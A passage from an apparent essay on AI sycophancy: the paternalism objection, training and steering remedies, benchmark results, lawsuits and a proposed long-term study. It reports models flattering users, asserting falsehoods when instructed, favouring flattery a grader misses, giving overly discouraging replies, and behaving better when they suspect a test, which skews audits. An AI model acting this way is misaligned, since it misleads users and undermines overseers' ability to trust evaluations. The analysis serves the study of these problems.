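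The system would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty on weak evidence. It could then describe the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different role. This addresses gradual harm better than judging each reply separately.

The proposal would also limit harm to other people. Under approval and reflective values, as defined here, Kate's interests matter only as far as Helen cares about her. An assistant whose aim included Kate's interests in their own right could have a reason to mention the emails even if Helen would never want to hear about them.

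To show why people value candour, Anderson and colleagues mention therapists, mentors and parents who don't agree to every request for candy. The example of parents also shows why critics fear that an assistant would treat Helen like a child, though she is an adult and has not asked for that.

### The paternalism objection

An assistant that acts on a theory of Helen's deeper values may be imposing its own values. It knows her only from what she has typed, often when she needed something. It has to fill in the rest from what people in general seem to want, or from what its developer thinks they should want. Even OpenAI's assumption that users seek truth and self-improvement is a theory of the good life, though a modest one. Some people care more about loyalty, and many sometimes want a rest from self-improvement.

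Helen would also find it hard to prove the assistant wrong. If she insists she means every word, it can conclude that she would feel differently once she had calmed down. Nobody can easily refute a claim about what she would want in circumstances that may never arise, so the idea of reflective values is easy to abuse, especially by a company that benefits from a particular answer.

Such mistakes do more harm when an assistant has many users. A friend who thinks sisters should always make up influences a few people, who also hear from friends who disagree. An assistant with the same view could press it on millions. Flattery mostly reinforces the different values people already have, so a mistaken theory of their deeper values could do more than flattery to push everyone's values in the same direction.

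In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues say they believe that each person has to discover their own values. They cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to help clients recognise what mattered to them. They therefore think that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned" it is. On this view, an assistant that pressured Helen into forgiving Kate could harm her in the same way as one that pressured her into hating Kate, even if forgiveness made her happier.

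This is a strong argument against overruling people or steering them without their knowledge. It is a weaker one against telling Helen about the emails, because she can judge for herself what they mean. It doesn't support flattery either, since an assistant that tells her she is right is also supplying a judgement. Sharma and colleagues don't condemn all deference. They point out that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and they judge such deference by whether the result fits the person's own values.

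### Four replies, and users who want flattery

Asking is the least intrusive way for an assistant to avoid imposing values. It needs much less confidence in its theory of Helen's values to ask her a question than to refuse her request. Suppose a person who sends a message and later regrets it suffers 10 units of harm. Someone who would have stood by the message suffers 1 unit from being asked and 8 from being refused. If either asking or refusing would prevent every regretted message, asking does more good than harm when more than 9% of people in Helen's position would regret sending it, while refusing does so only when more than 44% would. If asking prevented only half of those messages, its threshold would rise to 17%.

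But suppose Helen replies that she is probably being unfair, that she knows assistants flatter people, and that she wants one evening with somebody on her side. She has answered the question, and asking again every night would be nagging. Under OpenAI's guideline, such reminders should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". Asking helps people who had not noticed a conflict between what they want now and what they care about. It does little for someone like Carla, who will confirm that she wants agreement even if she came to want it through being flattered.

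The assistant could instead offer several views, such as how the message would read to Kate, what a friend who agreed with Helen would advise, and what a more doubtful friend would ask. Helen would then judge for herself. But the assistant would still have to choose which views to include, and giving a weak one equal space could also mislead her. If she has knowingly asked for one side, offering three amounts to declining her request. The assistant could give her the one-sided version and label it as such, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning people about flattery did little to reduce its influence.

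An assistant could also act on wishes that people have stated in calm moments. If Helen had once told the assistant to make her wait until morning before sending anything angry to her family, it could hold the message back on her own authority. This is the best of the four answers to the paternalism objection. OpenAI's resignation letter example uses a weaker version, because that user had mentioned wanting a stable income but had never asked the model to intervene.

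But an earlier wish is hard to enforce. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so Helen could cancel her request as soon as she became angry. To make it binding, a company would need something like the schemes that let gamblers bar themselves from betting sites. The request should also expire, or the assistant might hold her to values she had outgrown. Helen might also calmly ask the assistant to always take her side against Kate. A company that claimed to honour calm wishes would then have to flatter her, or admit that it was relying on its own view of what calm people should want.

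Finally, companies can let people opt out. OpenAI makes candour the default and lets users switch it off, whereas Anderson and colleagues want a well-being mode that users must switch on. Candour by default reaches people who have never thought about flattery. An optional mode imposes less on users, but will probably attract people already wary of flattery. Anderson and colleagues concede that even an optional mode can be somewhat paternalistic, because its labels and design steer people, and they want auditors to check these too. Helen would still be flattered under either system, because she would switch off candour or avoid the coach.

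None of these replies gives an assistant a reason to keep refusing an informed adult who wants flattery, and that seems right when the person only wants comfort for an evening. But Helen cannot consent on Kate's behalf, and the assistant can comfort Helen without helping her make accusations that it has reason to think are false.

Helen's consent to one evening of flattery also isn't consent to caring less about Kate a year later. She could knowingly accept that risk only if someone told her how large it was, and no one has measured it. Even with her consent, OpenAI's rule on real-world ties would set a limit if an assistant began to weaken her wish for other people's company. The rule might not apply if she became hostile only to Kate and stayed close to everyone else.

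### Instruction-following or value alignment

An assistant can protect a user's reflective values and still follow instructions, as long as the user's clear and informed instructions prevail. It can use its estimate of Helen's values to decide what to mention or ask, much as Seth Herd's "do what I mean and check" requires. If it lets that estimate override what she has knowingly asked for, it is practising value alignment instead, even if the values are supposed to be hers.

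OpenAI's rules on sycophancy and long-term goals therefore count as instruction-following. Its rule on real-world ties mixes instruction-following with value alignment, because the model is still obeying an instruction, but one that comes from OpenAI and expresses the company's view of what people need. Anthropic's approach is closer to value alignment, because it wants Claude to care about users' flourishing and weigh it in each case, although it also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

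An assistant that always defers in the end can still correct Helen's beliefs and give her time to think. It cannot protect her from a gradual change that she comes to welcome, because at every stage she would tell it to carry on. To prevent this, the assistant would need either a binding instruction from Helen before the change began or a developer willing to overrule her later. With a binding instruction, the assistant would still be following her instructions, but this would protect only people who had seen the danger in advance.

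## Training and testing assistants against sycophancy

A company can forbid flattery in its published rules and still produce a model that flatters, because people's approval continues to shape its training. Developers have tried to weaken that influence during training and to counteract it in the finished model.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is no guide

One method is to fine-tune a model on questions where the user's opinion has no bearing on the correct answer. Researchers collect claims known to be true or false, attach an invented user who believes or disbelieves each one at random, and train the model to answer correctly either way. Jerry Wei and others at Google tried this in 2023, and their models became roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to match a user's opinion on questions without a clearly correct answer. They tested the models on benchmark questions, not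 with real users.

Randomizing the invented user's opinions matters because, if the user were wrong in every example, a model could get a perfect score by always disagreeing. It would then probably go on to contradict users who were right. With random opinions, the user is right half the time, so always agreeing and always disagreeing both score 50%, and the model has to consider the claim itself to do better.

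The method works best for agreement with false claims, where researchers know the correct answer. There is no such answer for Helen's quarrel with her sister, so if a developer writes example replies to messages like hers, they will reflect the developer's view of how candid a reply should be. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how its rules apply in real situations, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Good examples may also have too little effect if the rest of training rewards approval, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

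### Rewards based on written principles

A developer can also write a principle, such as not praising work more than it deserves, have a second model score each answer against it, and use the score alongside the other reward signals. In theory, this can reduce any form of sycophancy that the second model can detect, including flattery and endorsing bad conduct.

OpenAI did something close to this when it trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score. The training reduced sycophantic answers to real users, which is the best evidence that a remedy works outside the laboratory, although some customers missed the older model's warmth. On the company's fixed test set, the version that reasons before answering was slightly less sycophantic than the main model, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.052, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that tracks benchmark results.

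A grader can only discourage flattery that it detects. In the earlier example of two equally weighted reward signals, the flattering answer scored 0.25 points higher than the frank one. If a grader took 0.5 points off every flattering answer, the frank answer would lead by 0.25. But if the grader detected only 40% of them, the average penalty would be 0.2, and the flattering answer would still lead by 0.05 on average. Training would also favour the kinds of flattery the grader misses, which are likely to be subtler.

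Training against sycophancy may also make an assistant colder. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may have had different causes, but a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in wet blanket responses.

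### Feedback after the consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. A developer could instead ask Helen to rate the assistant a week after she sent her message to Kate, and train on that rating. To avoid the wait, the developer can have another model simulate what happens next and show raters that outcome before they judge the advice.

Kaiqu Liang and others at Princeton tested the simulated version in 2025 with an assistant that gave shopping advice. The model trained on simulated hindsight helped real people achieve their goals more often than one trained on immediate ratings, and people were also more satisfied with it. So an assistant can be candid without losing users' approval when they soon discover whether its advice was right. A buyer quickly learns that a television lacks a feature the assistant promised, but Helen may never learn how Kate would have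 answered a gentler message.

Hindsight should help most with pleasing falsehoods and rash encouragement that people later regret. Anderson and colleagues want developers to use delayed outcomes, including more accurate beliefs and better relationships, which are harder to distort than a rating. But a system trained only to reduce regret could still do so by removing the values that cause people to feel it.

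### Changes to a model's internal activity

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these for many pairs of answers, each with one sycophantic and one candid answer to the same question, and average the differences. The result is a direction *d* that roughly corresponds to sycophancy. To make the model less sycophantic, they replace its activations *h* with *h* − α*d* as it writes, where α sets the strength of the change. This does not require retraining, and a developer can raise or lower α.

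Rimsky and others used this method to change how often Meta's Llama 2 gave sycophantic answers, with little loss of general ability. A 2024 paper by Chen and others, cited by Naveed and Fain, describes a related approach of finding the few components most responsible for sycophancy and retraining only those.

Both approaches assume that sycophancy can be separated from the rest of the model's manner. If most of the sycophantic answers in the pairs were also warm, subtracting the direction would make the model colder as well as more candid. Kirk and colleagues used this kind of change in a four-week trial with people, but they used it to adjust the model's friendliness, so the trial did not test a remedy for flattery.

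### Plain instructions

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. For their objective assistant, Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They compared this assistant with the same model without the instruction.

| Share of answers or comparisons | Ordinary model | Told to be objective |
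|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's opinion about language research (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Validated the user | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| Avoided direct disagreement | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Sided with both people in the same quarrel | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly | 54.3% | 53.0% |

The instruction greatly reduced several forms of sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. It helped least with advice about quarrels, which is the kind most likely to affect what people think they owe each other. The model read each of 1,591 disputes twice, told once from each side. It cleared both people in 392 disputes without the instruction and in 309 with it. Sometimes nobody is to blame, so not all of these are errors.

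Users' opinions of a piece of work also still affected the models' feedback on it. When a user said they really liked the work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the objective model's in 65.2%. When a user said they really disliked it, even the objective model became harsher in about 93%. Telling a model not to flatter evidently does not stop it from criticizing work more harshly when the user dislikes it.

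Among real users, trust and satisfaction fell. An instruction is easy to add, and users can do it themselves, but it affects only people who want candour or whose provider has chosen it for them. Rewards based on principles change the default for everyone, and would be the stronger remedy if developers also checked that assistants don't become cold or contradict users who are right.

### Benchmarks and system cards

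Most of the measures in the table come from public benchmarks. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and others, covers validation, indirectness, framing and quarrels told from both sides. SycophancyEval comes from the tests that Sharma and colleagues ran on early assistants. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists several others, including GlazeBench, which measures flattery, and one for multi-turn conversations. A model's rank depends on which benchmark a developer chooses.

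In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, and in August it published GPT-5's score. In October, it introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

By September 2026, these tests had become conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies and adapt their messages to the model's replies. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Long conversations can show whether an assistant gradually gives in to the user, which a single question cannot. But simulated users can't become dependent on the model, so the test measures whether the model invites reliance, not whether real users become reliant.

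Anthropic relies more on automated audits. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the model under test in an invented situation, and a judge model scores the transcript for several dozen kinds of behaviour. The scores depend on the choice of situations, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

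In April 2026 Anthropic used its public auditing tool, Petri, to rate models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning rarer or less severe sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic's expert testers still found that it tended to agree when users pushed back. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low. A business could therefore more easily get it to tell users pleasing falsehoods, whatever its sycophancy score with ordinary users.

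Sycophancy in real conversations varies by subject. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The overall rate therefore understates sycophancy on subjects closely connected to people's values.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape some choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic inferred this from the models' internal activity. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. Suppose a model flatters users in 9% of conversations when it doesn't suspect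 a test, and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 43% of audit conversations, the audit would report a rate of about 6%, a third lower than the 9% users would experience.

### Letters, lawsuits and laws

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to run safety tests before release, allow independent audits and directly notify users who had received such harmful outputs.

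Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions that three former federal officials drew up for companies. They include whether a company has run A/B tests to see if sycophantic or non-sycophantic behaviour keeps more users, whether the executives responsible for the problem are paid according to user growth, and whether longer memory makes models more sycophantic. Companies have no legal duty to answer, but their answers would reveal more about incentives than another benchmark score would.

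The lawsuits have focused on serious harms. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits allege that ChatGPT coached minors towards self-harm (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*). Texas also sued on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. Arizona's case also accuses the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety, as the title of the state's announcement indicates (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

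New laws mostly cover children and companion chatbots. New York and California enacted child-safety laws for AI in October 2026. California's earlier companion-chatbot law, SB 243, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). These measures give companies a strong reason to prevent replies that lead to visible injury. They will do less to prevent gradual changes in values, because someone who has come to care less about a sister and is content with that has no reason to sue.

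### Why a good score does not protect values

Benchmarks score what a model writes, not how it affects users. An assistant could pass every test in this section and still weaken Anna's concern for fairness, for example by mentioning only true facts that favour her. Failing badly could also do little harm if users enjoy the praise without taking it seriously.

An assistant's test scores can be only loosely related to its effects on people. The four versions of Naveed and Fain's assistant differed enormously in accuracy under pressure, but people changed their opinions about equally often with each. The direction of the changes differed, with people who talked to the objective version moving 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposed policy than those who used the ordinary one. So candour can influence people too, and a sycophancy benchmark would not measure that influence.

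Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests miss harms that build up over time, such as hardened beliefs and lost confidence in one's own abilities. They also cite research by Luettgau and others, who followed people after their conversations with AI and found that they readily took its personal advice but their well-being did not improve. A test of values would also have to follow people after the conversation.

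### How to test whether an assistant protects values

Such a test would randomly assign volunteers to the assistant, to a human adviser who writes to them, or to neither. The human adviser group is needed because talking a problem over with anyone can change what a person cares about. Trained advisers would be easiest to standardise, but without an assistant most people would ask a friend, and friends also flatter. A large study could include both trained advisers and friends.

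Before anyone received advice, the researchers would measure participants' values in ways that depend as little as possible on disputed facts. They could describe a quarrel, state plainly who was at fault, and ask how much that person owes the other. They could also ask how sure participants would need to be of their own fault before apologising. Participants would then write down which of their commitments they would hate to lose and which they would be glad to outgrow. This record would capture their reflective values imperfectly, but the researchers could use it to judge later changes without relying only on whether participants approved of them afterwards.

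Participants would then bring their own problems to the assistant or adviser for perhaps twelve weeks, with the assistant's memory on, as in ordinary use. Afterwards the researchers would run the belief-correction test. With everyone's consent, they could ask the other person in a quarrel for their account, show it to the participant, give them a few days to think, and repeat the original questions. They would ask the same questions three months after the advice ended to see whether any change had lasted.

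Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of how much a person at fault owes a friend fell from 5.6 to 5.2 with the assistant and from 5.6 to 5.5 with a human adviser. The assistant would have caused an extra fall of 0.3 points. If participants had said beforehand that they would hate such a change, and still rejected it when shown their old answers, that would be strong evidence of preference corruption. If they had feared the change but now welcomed it, the researchers should report those cases separately, because they can't determine by measurement whether to trust the participants' earlier or later judgment.

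The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 390 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 1,570 per group. If the study also measured the same people beforehand, and their scores before and after correlated at 0.7, the larger figure would fall to about 800, not counting those who drop out.

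It would also take about six months, and companies release models much more often than that. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)) and for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A company could not hold back every release for such a test, but it could run one continuously, with new volunteers on each major model, and look for changes in the first few weeks that predict the later results. It could then use those early signs to decide whether a model was ready for release.
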